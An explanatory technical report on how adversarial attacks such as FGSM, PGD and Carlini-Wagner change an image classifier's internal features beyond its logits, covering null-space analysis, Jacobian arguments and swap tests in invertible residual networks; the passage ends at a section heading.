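# What adversarial perturbations change inside a classifier besides its logits

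## Logits, the rest of the representation, and three attacks

An image classifier is a program that sorts images into a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "truck". Nearly all current image classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic steps whose constants (the weights) come from training on labelled images. An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the classifier gives a wrong answer. The change can be too small for a person to see.

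A network computes many thousands of intermediate numbers from an image and, at the very end, reduces them to one score per class. These scores are the logits, and the class with the largest logit is the network's answer. The common attacks try to change the logits because the logits determine the answer. It is a separate question whether these attacks also disturb the representation, which is the rest of what the network has computed about the image. This question matters to anyone trying to detect attacks or explain why adversarial examples exist.

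In the networks researchers have tested, standard attacks change more than the logits, but how much else changes, and what the change means, depends on the layer and the architecture. Bai, Bagchi and Inouye (2020), in *Exploring Adversarial Examples via Invertible Neural Networks*, found changes beyond the logits in an invertible network, one whose full output determines its input exactly. Results for ordinary networks are more mixed. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, found that attacks push the activations just before the logits close to the average for some wrong class, a change that largely shows up in the logits. In the early layers of the same networks, attacked images cluster by their true class about as well as clean ones do.

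### From image to logits

It helps to cut a classifier in two just before its last step. The first and much larger piece turns an image $x$ into a list of $n$ numbers, $h(x)$, the features. The layer that holds them is the last feature layer. The second piece is a single linear map that turns the features into $C$ logits, one per class:

$$z = W\,h(x) + b$$

Here $W$ is a table of weights with one row per class, and $b$ holds one constant offset per class, so each logit is a weighted sum of the features plus an offset. *Neural (Tangent Kernel) Collapse* (2023) defines a classifier this way and assumes $n > C$, because networks typically have many more features than classes.

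A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax gives the largest logit the largest probability, so it never changes the decision. It matters for training, which usually lowers the cross-entropy loss $J = -\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. This loss is small when the network gives the correct class a high probability.

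In *Visualizing Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Inputs*, for example, Steinberg and Munro (2021) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. The network has 18 layers and about 11 million weights, and it reduces these numbers to 512 features and then to 10 logits. It classified 92.76% of the test images correctly.

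The matrix $W$ maps 512 features to 10 logits, so it must lose some information. The directions $v$ in feature space with $Wv = 0$ form the null space of $W$, and moving the features any distance along one of them leaves every logit unchanged. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) state in *Contrasting Adversarial Perturbations* that the null space of a linear layer with $n$ inputs has dimension $n - \operatorname{rank}(W)$. Since $W$ has 10 rows, its rank is at most 10, and the null space has at least 502 dimensions.

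In a toy example with three features, two classes and no offsets, let the rows of $W$ be $(1, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 1)$. The features $(3, 2, 1)$ and $(4, 1, 2)$ both give the logits $(5, 3)$, because their difference $(1, -1, 1)$ lies in the null space, even though all three features changed. Directions in the null space usually mix many features, so one cannot find the null space by looking for features that the classifier ignores.

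Softmax discards a little more information, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, as Chen and colleagues also note. In the toy network, the features $(4, 2, 2)$ give logits $(6, 4)$, each one higher than before, and the first class keeps its probability of about 88%. The probabilities depend only on differences between logits, so nine numbers determine them in a ten-class classifier. If $W$ has full rank, one more direction in feature space, in addition to the 502, raises all ten logits equally and changes no probability.

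A given null-space move may not correspond to an actual image, because there are many combinations of 512 feature values that the earlier layers never produce. In many networks, for instance, the last features cannot be negative. The count is therefore an upper limit on the number of independent directions in which the features can change without changing the logits. Experiments are needed to measure how many of these directions an attack uses.

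### Two versions of the non-logit part

In this report, the non-logit part of a representation is the part that has no effect on the logits. It takes a different form in each of the two kinds of network the evidence comes from.

In an ordinary network the non-logit part is the component of the features in the null space of $W$. Suppose an attack changes the features by $\Delta = h(x') - h(x)$, where $x'$ is the attacked image. One can split this change into two pieces at right angles to each other:

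$$\Delta = W^{+}W\,\Delta + (I - W^{+}W)\,\Delta$$

where $W^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $W$, a stand-in for the inverse that a non-square table lacks. The first piece lies in the row space, the directions that the rows of $W$ span, and it accounts for the whole change in the logits. The second piece lies in the null space and accounts for none of it. The split is cheap to compute and still in use: *A Nonlinear Singular Value Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) trains networks that can also run backwards, holds a logit fixed, moves through the null space of the final layer and decodes the results into images.

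A change in a random direction among 512 dimensions has, on average, 502/512 of its squared length, or about 98%, in a null space of 502 dimensions. Finding that most of an attack's change does not affect the logits is therefore not very informative by itself, and it is more useful to measure how far the attack's share differs from this 98% baseline.

An invertible network loses no information, so the null-space definition doesn't apply at its output. If 3,072 numbers go in, 3,072 must come out. A handful of the outputs serve as logits, and the non-logit part is all the others. Bai and colleagues call these the non-logits, while *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), which also works with fully invertible networks, calls them nuisance variables. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, which would break the one-to-one match,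 so Bai and colleagues fixed the first logit at zero.

The two definitions measure different things. The last feature layer of an ordinary network holds only the information that earlier layers kept, whereas the non-logit outputs of an invertible network hold everything about the image that the logits lack, including the background and grain. In the invertible case, these outputs are also partly arbitrary. Suppose a network has logits $u$ and other outputs $r$. A second invertible network could have the same logits but other outputs $r + g(u)$, for any function $g$. An attack that changed only $u$ in the first network would change both parts in the second. Whether an attack changes the non-logit outputs therefore depends partly on how the particular network arranges its outputs.

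### Measuring a small change

An attack adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the image, and "slightly" needs a number. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, list the three measures in common use, for colour values that run from 0 to 1:

- $L_0$ counts the pixels that differ.
- $L_2$ is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares of all the changes.
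- $L_\infty$, also called the max norm, is the largest change to any single value.

They add that none of these perfectly measures what people see as similar, and they take no position on which is best.

An attack's budget, written $\varepsilon$, is the largest perturbation it may use. On CIFAR-10 the usual $L_\infty$ budget is 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may shift every value by up to 8. The usual $L_2$ budget is 128/255, or about 0.5. An attack that shifts all 3,072 values by the full 8/255 covers an $L_2$ distance of about 1.74, more than three times the $L_2$ budget, so the two budgets are not equivalent.

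### FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the simplest of the three attacks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, asked which perturbation raises the loss most within an $L_\infty$ budget, if one treats the loss as a straight-line function of the image. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives the slope of the loss with respect to each colour value. Under a max norm every value may move by $\varepsilon$ independently of the others, so the best choice is to move each one by the full $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction its slope points uphill:

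$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

The attack requires a single gradient computation. It works because many tiny changes pushing the same way add up. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier to 99.9% and that of a deeper network to 89.4%.

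Real networks are not straight lines, and one large step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard tool. It starts from a random point within the budget and repeats

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

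where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$, the projection, brings the image back to the nearest point within the budget if a step has left it. For an $L_\infty$ budget this means clipping each value. The same procedure without the random start is the basic iterative method (BIM). Both FGSM and PGD also come in a targeted form, in which the attacker names the wrong class that the network should report and steps downhill on the loss for that class.

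Carlini and Wagner turned the problem round. Instead of fixing a budget and doing the most damage within it, their attack looks for the smallest perturbation that does the job. Its $L_2$ version, for a target class $t$, minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x + \delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

subject to $x + \delta$ being a valid image. The inner difference is the logit margin, the lead of the strongest other class over the target. With logits of 5 for "cat" and 3 for "dog" and "dog" as the target, $f$ is 2, and it reaches zero when "dog" draws level. The constant $\kappa$ sets how far ahead the target has to get before the penalty stops falling; Carlini and Wagner used zero. The constant $c$ weighs success against size, and a binary search finds the smallest value that still works. They compared seven candidates for $f$ and found the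 logit margin most effective, with cross-entropy, until then the usual choice, among the worst. The original attack is targeted, but there is an untargeted version too, which *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the paper for a widely used software library, describes. Readers should also know that "CW" in a results table sometimes means only the margin loss, run inside PGD with a fixed budget, as in the tests by Mądry and colleagues.

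The settings below, all for CIFAR-10, show what experimenters actually run.

| Work | Attack | Budget | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | PGD | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 7 of 2/255 |
| Su and colleagues | PGD | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 10 of 2/255 |
| Su and colleagues | PGD | $L_2$, 128/255 | 10 of 15/255 |
| Steinberg and Munro | FGSM | $L_\infty$, 3/255 | 1 |
| Steinberg and Munro | BIM | $L_\infty$, 3/255 | 10 of 1/255 |
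| Steinberg and Munro | Carlini-Wagner | none ($L_2$) | up to 1,000 |

Steinberg and Munro attacked their network with a small perturbation budget of 3/255. Of the test images it had classified correctly, the network still got 17.2% right after FGSM, 0.5% after BIM and none after Carlini-Wagner. The Carlini-Wagner perturbations were so small that rounding the attacked images to the 256 levels of an ordinary image file nearly undid the attack. Bai and colleagues also report a much smaller $L_2$ distance for Carlini-Wagner (0.085) than for FGSM (1.73, almost the maximum that a budget of 8/255 allows). Any comparison of how far different attacks move a representation has to account for this twentyfold difference in the size of the input perturbations.

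Adversarial training is a defense that attacks the training images during training and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked versions. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM. Mądry and colleagues did it with PGD, searching for the weights $\theta$ that minimize the worst loss within the budget, $\min_\theta \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{\delta} J(x + \delta, y)\big]$.

### What the objectives leave out

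For all their differences, the three attacks steer by the same few numbers. The cross-entropy loss is a function of the logits alone, $J = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$, and its gradient with respect to the image is a weighted sum of differences between logit gradients:

$$\nabla_x J = \sum_i p_i\,\big(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\big)$$

Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, worked out what this implies for targeted attacks. While the network is still confident in its original class, the sum reduces to the gradient of the original class's logit minus the gradient of the target's logit. That is also the gradient of the Carlini-Wagner margin when the original class is the target's strongest rival, so cross-entropy and the margin initially push the input in the same direction. Later, the cross-entropy gradient shrinks toward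 zero as the network becomes confident in the target class, whereas the margin keeps its full slope until the target leads by $\kappa$, when its gradient becomes zero. With $\kappa$ at zero, this happens at the boundary between the classes, which is a large part of why Carlini-Wagner perturbations are so small.

Besides the logits, the attacks consider only the size of the change to the pixels, which FGSM and PGD limit with a budget and Carlini-Wagner penalizes with the term $\|\delta\|_2^2$. Their objectives neither reward nor penalize changes to the non-logit part. Two attacked images with equal logits and equally large perturbations therefore count as equally good, even if their features lie far apart in the null space.

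Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from many random points around the same image and found that the runs ended at very similar loss values. The perturbations, however, were nearly at right angles to one another and about as far apart as random points within the budget would be.

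## Why an attack on the logits also moves the rest

An attack generally changes the non-logit part even when its objective ignores that part. The attacker can change features only by changing pixels, and changing one pixel usually changes many features at once.

*The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) shows that if an attacker could edit the features directly, the best edit for turning class $y$ into class $t$ would be along $w_t - w_y$, the difference between the two classes' rows of $W$. Any part of the edit at right angles to that direction would use up budget without helping $t$ overtake $y$. Since $w_t - w_y$ lies in the row space of $W$, this edit would leave the non-logit part, which lies in the null space, unchanged. A real attacker has to find a change to the image that produces a similar change in the features, and such a change usually alters the features in other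 ways too.

### The first-order picture

Over a short enough distance, a network behaves like a linear map. If one pixel value rises slightly, each feature changes by that amount times some slope. The Jacobian collects these slopes in a table with one row per feature and one column per pixel value, so it is 512 by 3,072 for the network of Steinberg and Munro. It gets a bold $\mathbf{J}$, because the plain $J$ already stands for the loss. A small perturbation $\delta$ then changes the features by

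$$\Delta \approx \mathbf{J}\,\delta$$

*On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming* (2018) derives this kind of approximation by replacing each layer in turn with a linear function and chaining the results.

Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits. For cross-entropy, $g$ is the vector of softmax probabilities minus a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, a form that *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) also uses. The chain rule gives the gradient with respect to the pixels as $\mathbf{J}^\top W^\top g$. A step of size $\eta$ along it changes the image and the features by

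$$\delta = \eta\,\mathbf{J}^\top W^\top g, \qquad \Delta \approx \eta\,\mathbf{J}\mathbf{J}^\top W^\top g$$

The vector $W^\top g$ is a weighted sum of the rows of $W$, so it lies in the row space. The multiplication by $\mathbf{J}\mathbf{J}^\top$ can carry it out of the row space, and the part that ends up in the null space is

$$\eta\,(I - W^{+}W)\,\mathbf{J}\mathbf{J}^\top W^\top g$$

This is zero only if $\mathbf{J}\mathbf{J}^\top$ keeps $W^\top g$ within the row space. Each entry of $\mathbf{J}\mathbf{J}^\top$ is the dot product of two features' pixel gradients, and it is large when both features respond strongly to the same pixels. The last-layer features all depend on the same early layers, so there is little reason to expect their gradients to be orthogonal.

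*Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues, 2021) contains the same calculation for the logits, which amounts to multiplying $\Delta$ by $W$. The paper assumes that the linear approximation holds and leaves its justification open. The null-space formula above is derived from the same algebra, not from experiments. It gives a reason to expect the non-logit part to move, but doesn't predict by how much.

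### A two-feature example

Suppose an image has two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a network computes two features from them:

$$a = x_1, \qquad b = 2x_1 + x_2, \qquad \mathbf{J} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The only logit that varies equals $a$, so $b$ is the non-logit part. To raise $a$, an attacker follows its gradient, $(1, 0)$. This step raises $a$ by 1 and $b$ by 2 because both features depend on $x_1$, though the change in $b$ doesn't help the attacker.

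To raise $a$ by 1 and leave $b$ unchanged, the attacker must raise $x_1$ by 1 and lower $x_2$ by 2 to cancel the effect of $x_1$ on $b$. This perturbation, $(1, -2)$, has length $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.24. A logits-only attack therefore needs a perturbation more than twice as large to produce the same logits. Swapped images in an invertible network combine the logits of one input with the non-logit part of another. Swapping therefore also changes only the logits, although the change to the image need not be small.

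Changing $a$ while keeping $b$ fixed takes a perturbation $1/\sin\theta$ times as large as one that lets $b$ change, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients, here about 27 degrees. The perturbation would not need to be any larger if the gradients were at right angles. If they were parallel, as with $b = 2a$, no perturbation could change $a$ alone.

In a real network, the attacker would have to keep 502 feature dimensions fixed but could also change far more pixels. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) analyses attacks confined to a randomly chosen subspace of $m$ out of $d$ dimensions. If the classifier's boundaries are flat enough, such an attack needs a perturbation about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as large as an unrestricted one. Keeping 502 dimensions fixed leaves 2,570 of the 3,072 input dimensions. So if the gradients of the non-logit features were unrelated to those of the logits,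 a logits-only attack would need a perturbation only about 9% larger. If a real network required a much larger perturbation, that would be evidence that the two sets of gradients overlap strongly.

The overlap works in both directions, because $\mathbf{J}\mathbf{J}^\top$ is symmetric. A step along the gradient of $b$, which is $(2, 1)$, raises $b$ by 5 and $a$ by 2. In *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017) did something similar to large networks, using the Jacobian of one hidden layer, and ignoring the logits, to look for a single perturbation that would disturb that layer as much as possible across 64 images. They added it to 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, changing no pixel value by more than 10 on a 0 to 255 scale. The best of these perturbations changed the predicted class for 60% of the images in one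 network, and for 52% and 44% in two others. This shows that a large disturbance inside a network tends to reach the logits. It is weaker evidence about the null space of the last hidden layer, which nothing uses, because the layers they attacked feed into later ones.

As with the outputs of an invertible network, the result depends partly on how the network arranges its features. Replacing the second feature with $b - 2a$, which equals $x_2$, would keep every logit the same, but the step $(1, 0)$ would then leave that feature unchanged.

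### The three attacks in turn

FGSM keeps only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so its effect on the features is approximately

$$\Delta \approx \varepsilon\,\mathbf{J}\,\operatorname{sign}(\mathbf{J}^\top W^\top g)$$

FGSM chooses these signs without using the gradient of $b$, and taking signs can move $b$ even when a plain gradient step would not. Suppose the gradient of $a$ is $(2, 1)$ and that of $b$ is $(-1, 2)$, which are at right angles. The plain gradient step $(2, 1)$ raises $a$ by 5 and leaves $b$ unchanged. FGSM moves both pixels equally, so its step $(1, 1)$ raises $a$ by 3 and $b$ by 1.

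PGD recomputes the gradient after every step, so the total change in the features is roughly the sum of many small changes, each with its own Jacobian. If one step shifts the features within the null space, the loss stays the same, so optimizing the loss doesn't require later steps to reverse the shift. These shifts may add up or partly cancel. The random starting point adds another shift before the first gradient step. Later steps will counteract its effect on the logits if that effect works against the attack, but they won't counteract the part of the shift that lies in the null space.

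The projection in PGD doesn't help either, because it limits how much the pixels change, not the features. With a budget of 1 per pixel, it would cut the step $(2, 1)$ in the last example to $(1, 1)$, and $b$ would move again. The $L_2$ version of PGD divides the gradient by its length instead of taking its signs, so each step follows the formula with $\mathbf{J}\mathbf{J}^\top$ directly.

Carlini-Wagner looks for the smallest perturbation that succeeds. Let $v = w_t - w_y$, where $t$ is the target class and $y$ its strongest rival, and let $m$ be the gap in logits that the attack has to close. The linear version of the problem is to minimize $\|\delta\|_2^2$ subject to $v^\top \mathbf{J}\,\delta = m$. Its solution is

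$$\delta = \frac{m\,\mathbf{J}^\top v}{\|\mathbf{J}^\top v\|_2^2}$$

which is again a step along a gradient. Its effect on the features is proportional to $\mathbf{J}\mathbf{J}^\top v$. The perturbation is smaller than those of the other attacks, and so is the change in the features, but making a linear step smaller doesn't alter how the change divides between the row space and the null space.

Of the three attacks, Carlini-Wagner most clearly discourages leaving the non-logit part unchanged, because its objective penalizes the size of the perturbation. Requiring $b$ to stay fixed adds a constraint, which cannot reduce the size of the smallest solution. In the two-feature example, it would raise the penalty $\|\delta\|_2^2$ from 1 to 5.

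### Whether training prevents the overlap

The training loss, like the attacks' objectives, depends on the features only through the logits, so it does not directly constrain the part of the features that doesn't affect the logits.

High accuracy is also weak evidence about a classifier's Jacobian. Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018) demonstrated this in *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* with a four-layer network that classified photographs of house numbers with 92.0% accuracy. They edited its first layer to make the network far more sensitive to changes along 32 directions in which the training images hardly vary. The accuracy remained 92.0%, but the median size of a successful attack fell from 1.5 to 0.067 in $L_2$ distance.

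Gradient descent, however, may be more likely to reach some networks than others with the same loss. In *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, Ji and Telgarsky (2018) studied networks without nonlinear steps, trained to separate two classes that a flat boundary can separate perfectly. They proved that with unlimited training each weight matrix approaches rank one, so its outputs all lie along a single line. This line aligns with the one input direction to which the next layer responds. In the limit, every change in the last features therefore lies along the single row of $W$, and neither an attack nor noise could move the non-logit part.

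Real classifiers are much further from this limit. Ji and Telgarsky found a weaker form of the effect in the last three layers of an older image classifier, AlexNet, trained on CIFAR-10. They measured how strongly each weight matrix concentrates on its leading direction. This measurement covers only half of the theorem, since it doesn't show whether neighboring layers line up.

*Residual Alignment* (Li and Papyan, 2024) gives evidence from residual networks (ResNets), in which each block computes a correction and adds it to its input, which a skip connection carries forward unchanged. Li and Papyan measured the Jacobian of each block's correction and found that, after training, the strongest directions line up across blocks. In fully connected ResNets, where every unit in a layer is linked to every unit in the next, these Jacobians had a rank no higher than the number of classes. That would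 limit how many independent directions of change the blocks can amplify.

Alignment between the blocks would not stop other changes from getting through, because the skip connections carry them forward. In one 16-block network, the strongest response of each block $i$ after the fifth was about $1/i$. If the alignment were perfect, a change along the shared direction would grow by a factor of $1 + 1/i$ at each of these blocks, or nearly threefold across all of them. Changes in other directions would pass through without this growth, so the part of the change that affects the logits might grow relative to the rest.

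Li and Papyan also measured the alignment under favorable conditions. They used strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which they say strengthens the alignment. They evaluated the Jacobians on training images and observed different growth at the boundary between classes, where attacks move an image. Their fully connected network reached only 58.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The alignment disappeared when they removed the skip connections.

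### Attacks compared with random noise

Random noise also moves the non-logit part, because nothing confines its effect on the features to the row space. If each pixel value receives independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the features change by an average squared length of $\sigma^2\|\mathbf{J}\|_F^2$, where $\|\mathbf{J}\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared slopes. The table compares three perturbations of length 1 in the two-feature example; for noise, the length and the changes are root-mean-square averages.

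| Perturbation | Change in $a$ | Change in $b$ | Share of squared change in $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient step, $(1, 0)$ | 1 | 2 | 80% |
| Logits-only step, $(1, -2)$ scaled to length 1 | 0.45 | 0 | 0% |
| Random noise | 0.71 | 1.58 | 83% |

Finding 80% of an attack's effect outside the logits would therefore be hardly unusual. It is more useful to compare the attack with pixel noise of the same size. Pixel noise is also a better baseline than the 98% figure for a random direction among 512 features, because $\mathbf{J}$ stretches some directions more than others. Noise that is equally strong in every pixel direction therefore isn't equally strong in every feature direction.

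The two-pixel example makes noise look more effective against the logits than it is. In $d$ dimensions, about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of a random perturbation's length lies along any one chosen direction. Noise in 3,072 pixel values therefore changes the gap between two logits by about 1/55 as much as a gradient step of the same length. *Robustness of classifiers* gives the same $\sqrt{d}$ ratio for classifiers with sufficiently flat boundaries, and Goodfellow and colleagues remarked that noise within a max-norm limit often has essentially no effect. Training with noise doesn't seem to protect a network much either. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) reports that it did little to make networks trained on CIFAR-10 less susceptible to attacks.

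The non-logit part has many more dimensions than the logits, and noise moves all of them slightly, so the small changes can add up to a large one. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) proves that, in convolutional networks with random weights, a layer with as many channels as the one before it is unlikely to shrink any one fixed change by more than a constant factor. The guarantee is strong only for layers with thousands of channels, and trained networks may behave differently.

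A plain gradient step should change the features more than noise of equal length. To first order, the 512 features can respond to at most 512 independent pixel directions, so at least 2,560 of the 3,072 directions have no effect on them. On average, at least five-sixths of the squared length of noise lies in those directions, and none of the gradient step's does. The step may not have this advantage for the non-logit part of the features alone. If that part's gradients were at right angles to the step, the step would leave it unchanged, but noise would still change it.

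Roth and colleagues made this comparison on CIFAR-10, using PGD perturbations and noise of about the same expected length. PGD moved the last features significantly farther than noise did. It also moved them farther along the weight difference between the true class and the wrong one than noise moved them along any weight difference. This supports the first-order picture, but they reported the length of the whole feature change, which doesn't show whether PGD also moved the features farther than noise within the null space.

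*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) compares attacked images with harmlessly transformed ones in 12 combinations of dataset and network. From one layer to the next, attacks amplified the change in the representation beyond the benign level much more often than the harmless transformations did.

Experimenters have to match the size of the random noise to the size of the attack's perturbation. On CIFAR-10, noise drawn uniformly from within a max-norm budget of 8/255 has a typical $L_2$ length of about 1.00, against about 1.74 for FGSM. Noise that moves every value by exactly 8/255, up or down at random, matches FGSM in both max-norm and $L_2$ length. Carlini-Wagner perturbations differ in size from image to image, so experimenters have to match the noise to each one separately.

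Attacks should also change the features along fewer directions than noise does. If $\mathbf{J}$ were the same for every image, all plain gradient steps on a ten-class network would change the features within a space of at most nine dimensions, because $g$ has ten entries that sum to zero, while noise would not have this limit. *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (2024) applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to the changes that attacks cause in hidden layers. A small subset of directions accounted for most of the variation. This fits the derivation, but the real Jacobian differs between images, and noise could produce a similar pattern if the network strongly amplifies a few directions.

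### Where the linear picture fails

Because of curvature, a perturbation can move a feature whose first-order change, given by the Jacobian, is zero. If $a = x_1$ and $b = x_2 + x_1^2$, the two gradients are at right angles when $x_1 = 0$. To first order, the step $(1, 0)$ from there leaves $b$ unchanged, but it actually raises $b$ by 1. *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming* makes the related point that higher-order terms may matter most when a perturbation lies in the null space of the Jacobian.

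ReLUs make predictions from the Jacobian fail more abruptly. A ReLU is the operation $\max(0, u)$, which most image classifiers apply after many of their layers. For negative $u$, its output and slope are both zero, so the Jacobian doesn't reflect how the output changes once $u$ becomes positive. For example, $b = \max(0, 2x_1 - 0.5)$ has zero slope at $x_1 = 0$, yet a step of 1 in $x_1$ raises $b$ to 1.5. If $u$ starts positive and becomes negative partway through a step, the output stays at zero for the rest of the step, so it changes less than predicted.

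When Roth and colleagues moved an image along its attack direction, the networks they attacked were close to linear in one respect: the image's features changed at a nearly constant rate along the relevant weight difference. That is a single direction in the row space, so the result doesn't show how linear the changes in the null space are.

Some training methods destroy the linearity. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) trained a ResNet-18 on images attacked with FGSM and tracked gradient alignment, a measure of how similar the loss gradients are at different points within the budget. Around the 23rd epoch, alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch, and accuracy against PGD collapsed at the same time. In a much smaller network with one convolutional layer, setting a single filter to zero raised alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, so a small part of a network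 can be responsible for most of the nonlinearity. According to *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), earlier experiments found that this kind of collapse began once the budget exceeded 6/255, which is below the usual 8/255.

Errors can also build up over many steps. PGD may take ten steps and Carlini-Wagner a thousand, and the Jacobian at the starting image may be a poor approximation by the last steps. Researchers who only want to measure the change in the features don't need the Jacobian. They can run the network on the clean and attacked images and subtract one set of features from the other. The split of this difference into row space and null space is exact because the final layer is linear.

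## Swapping logits between clean and attacked images in an invertible network

Attacks should change the non-logit part of a representation because it depends on the same pixels as the logits, but this doesn't determine how much it changes. In December 2020, Bai and colleagues tested this on a trained invertible network, which let them combine the logits of an attacked image with the non-logit part of the clean original and compute the image that would produce that combination. If the attack had changed only the logits, the result would be the attacked image. The resulting pictures looked nothing like photographs, and they concluded that FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner all change both parts together.

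That conclusion is very probably correct for the network Bai and colleagues tested. But the pictures don't reliably show how large the change is, and the researchers did not run the same test on a harmless perturbation.

### How to run a residual network backwards

Each block of a residual network adds a correction $R(x)$ to its input:

$$F(x) = x + R(x)$$

A residual block, which outputs $x + R(x)$, can give different inputs the same output. If $R(x) = -x$, for example, every output is zero. Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues (2019), in *Invertible Residual Networks*, proved that a block is invertible whenever $R$ has a Lipschitz constant $L$ below 1, where $L$ is the largest factor by which $R$ can multiply the distance between two inputs. When $L < 1$, the values of $R$ at two different inputs are always closer together than the inputs are, so adding them can't make the outputs equal.

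There is no formula for the inverse, but one can compute it by fixed-point iteration, a form of repeated guessing. If $y$ is the output of a block, its input must satisfy $x = y - R(x)$. One starts with the guess $x^0 = y$ and repeats

$$x^{k+1} = y - R(x^k)$$

Each round multiplies the remaining error by at most $L$. For example, if $R(x) = x/2$ and the input was 2, the output is 3. The guesses are then 3, 1.5, 2.25, 1.875 and so on, and the error halves each time. Undoing the blocks this way from last to first inverts the whole network.

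In the image classifiers of Behrmann and colleagues, each correction consists of three convolutions (linear filters that slide across the image), with nonlinear steps between them that never increase distances. Training rescales the weights of each convolution so that it stretches distances by a factor of at most about $c$, which is set below 1. With $c = 0.9$, this constraint raised the error on CIFAR-10 only slightly, from 6.69% to 6.78%. With $c = 0.5$, the error was 8.71%. Between 5 and 20 rounds of guessing per block were enough to reconstruct CIFAR-10 photographs with no visible error. The same procedure failed on the unconstrained network.

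### Making the last layers invertible

These classifiers still end in a ReLU, an average over image positions, and a linear map to the logits. These ordinary layers lose information, and Bai and colleagues replaced all three.

A leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by a small positive constant instead of setting them to zero as a ReLU does, so dividing the negative outputs by that constant recovers the original numbers.

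For the average and the linear map they substituted Householder reflections. A Householder reflection is the linear map $P = I - 2qq^\top$, where $q$ is a vector of length 1. It mirrors a vector in the plane at right angles to $q$, so it preserves all lengths, and applying it twice restores the original. To see how a reflection can stand in for an average, take two numbers $a$ and $b$ and compute

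$$\frac{a+b}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad \frac{a-b}{\sqrt 2}$$

The pair $((a+b)/\sqrt 2, (a-b)/\sqrt 2)$ is a reflection of $(a, b)$. The first number is the average times $\sqrt 2$. The second keeps the difference, which an ordinary average would discard, and becomes part of the non-logit outputs. For example, 3 and 5 become 5.66 and −1.41, from which we can recover 3 and 5.

Bai and colleagues' claim that this substitution loses no representational power is too strong, because a reflection preserves lengths and a general linear map need not. However, the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 91.44% to 92.22%.

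The original networks also add 13 channels of zeros to the three color channels of each image before the first block, so 13,312 of the 16,384 input values per image are zero. Inverting an edited representation would usually give nonzero values in those 13 channels, and no image corresponds to such an input. Bai and colleagues therefore removed the padding, which lowered accuracy to 90.00%. Without padding, and with the first logit fixed at zero, the network maps the 3,072 pixel values of an image to nine free logits and 3,063 non-logit outputs.

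### The swap test

Let $(u, w)$ be the logits and non-logit outputs for a clean image, and $(u', w')$ those for the same image after an attack. Bai and colleagues formed the two mixed pairs and inverted them:

- $(u, w')$ has the clean logits and the attacked non-logit part.
- $(u', w)$ has the attacked logits and the clean non-logit part.

If an attack changed only the logits, the rest of the network's output would be the same for the clean image ($w$) and the attacked image ($w'$). Inverting the clean logits with $w'$ would then give the clean image, inverting the attacked logits with $w$ would give the attacked image, and both would look normal. Neither looked normal for any of the three attacks tested, FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner. Bai and colleagues describe the swapped images as out of distribution, meaning unlike the images the network was trained on, and call those from FGSM and PGD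 unrecognizable. They report similar results for Carlini-Wagner, with a smaller change in the images made from $w'$.

They had expected attacks to change only the logits and found it "somewhat surprising" that the irrelevant part also changed. The Jacobian argument in the previous section makes this less surprising.

### Attacks that start from the representation

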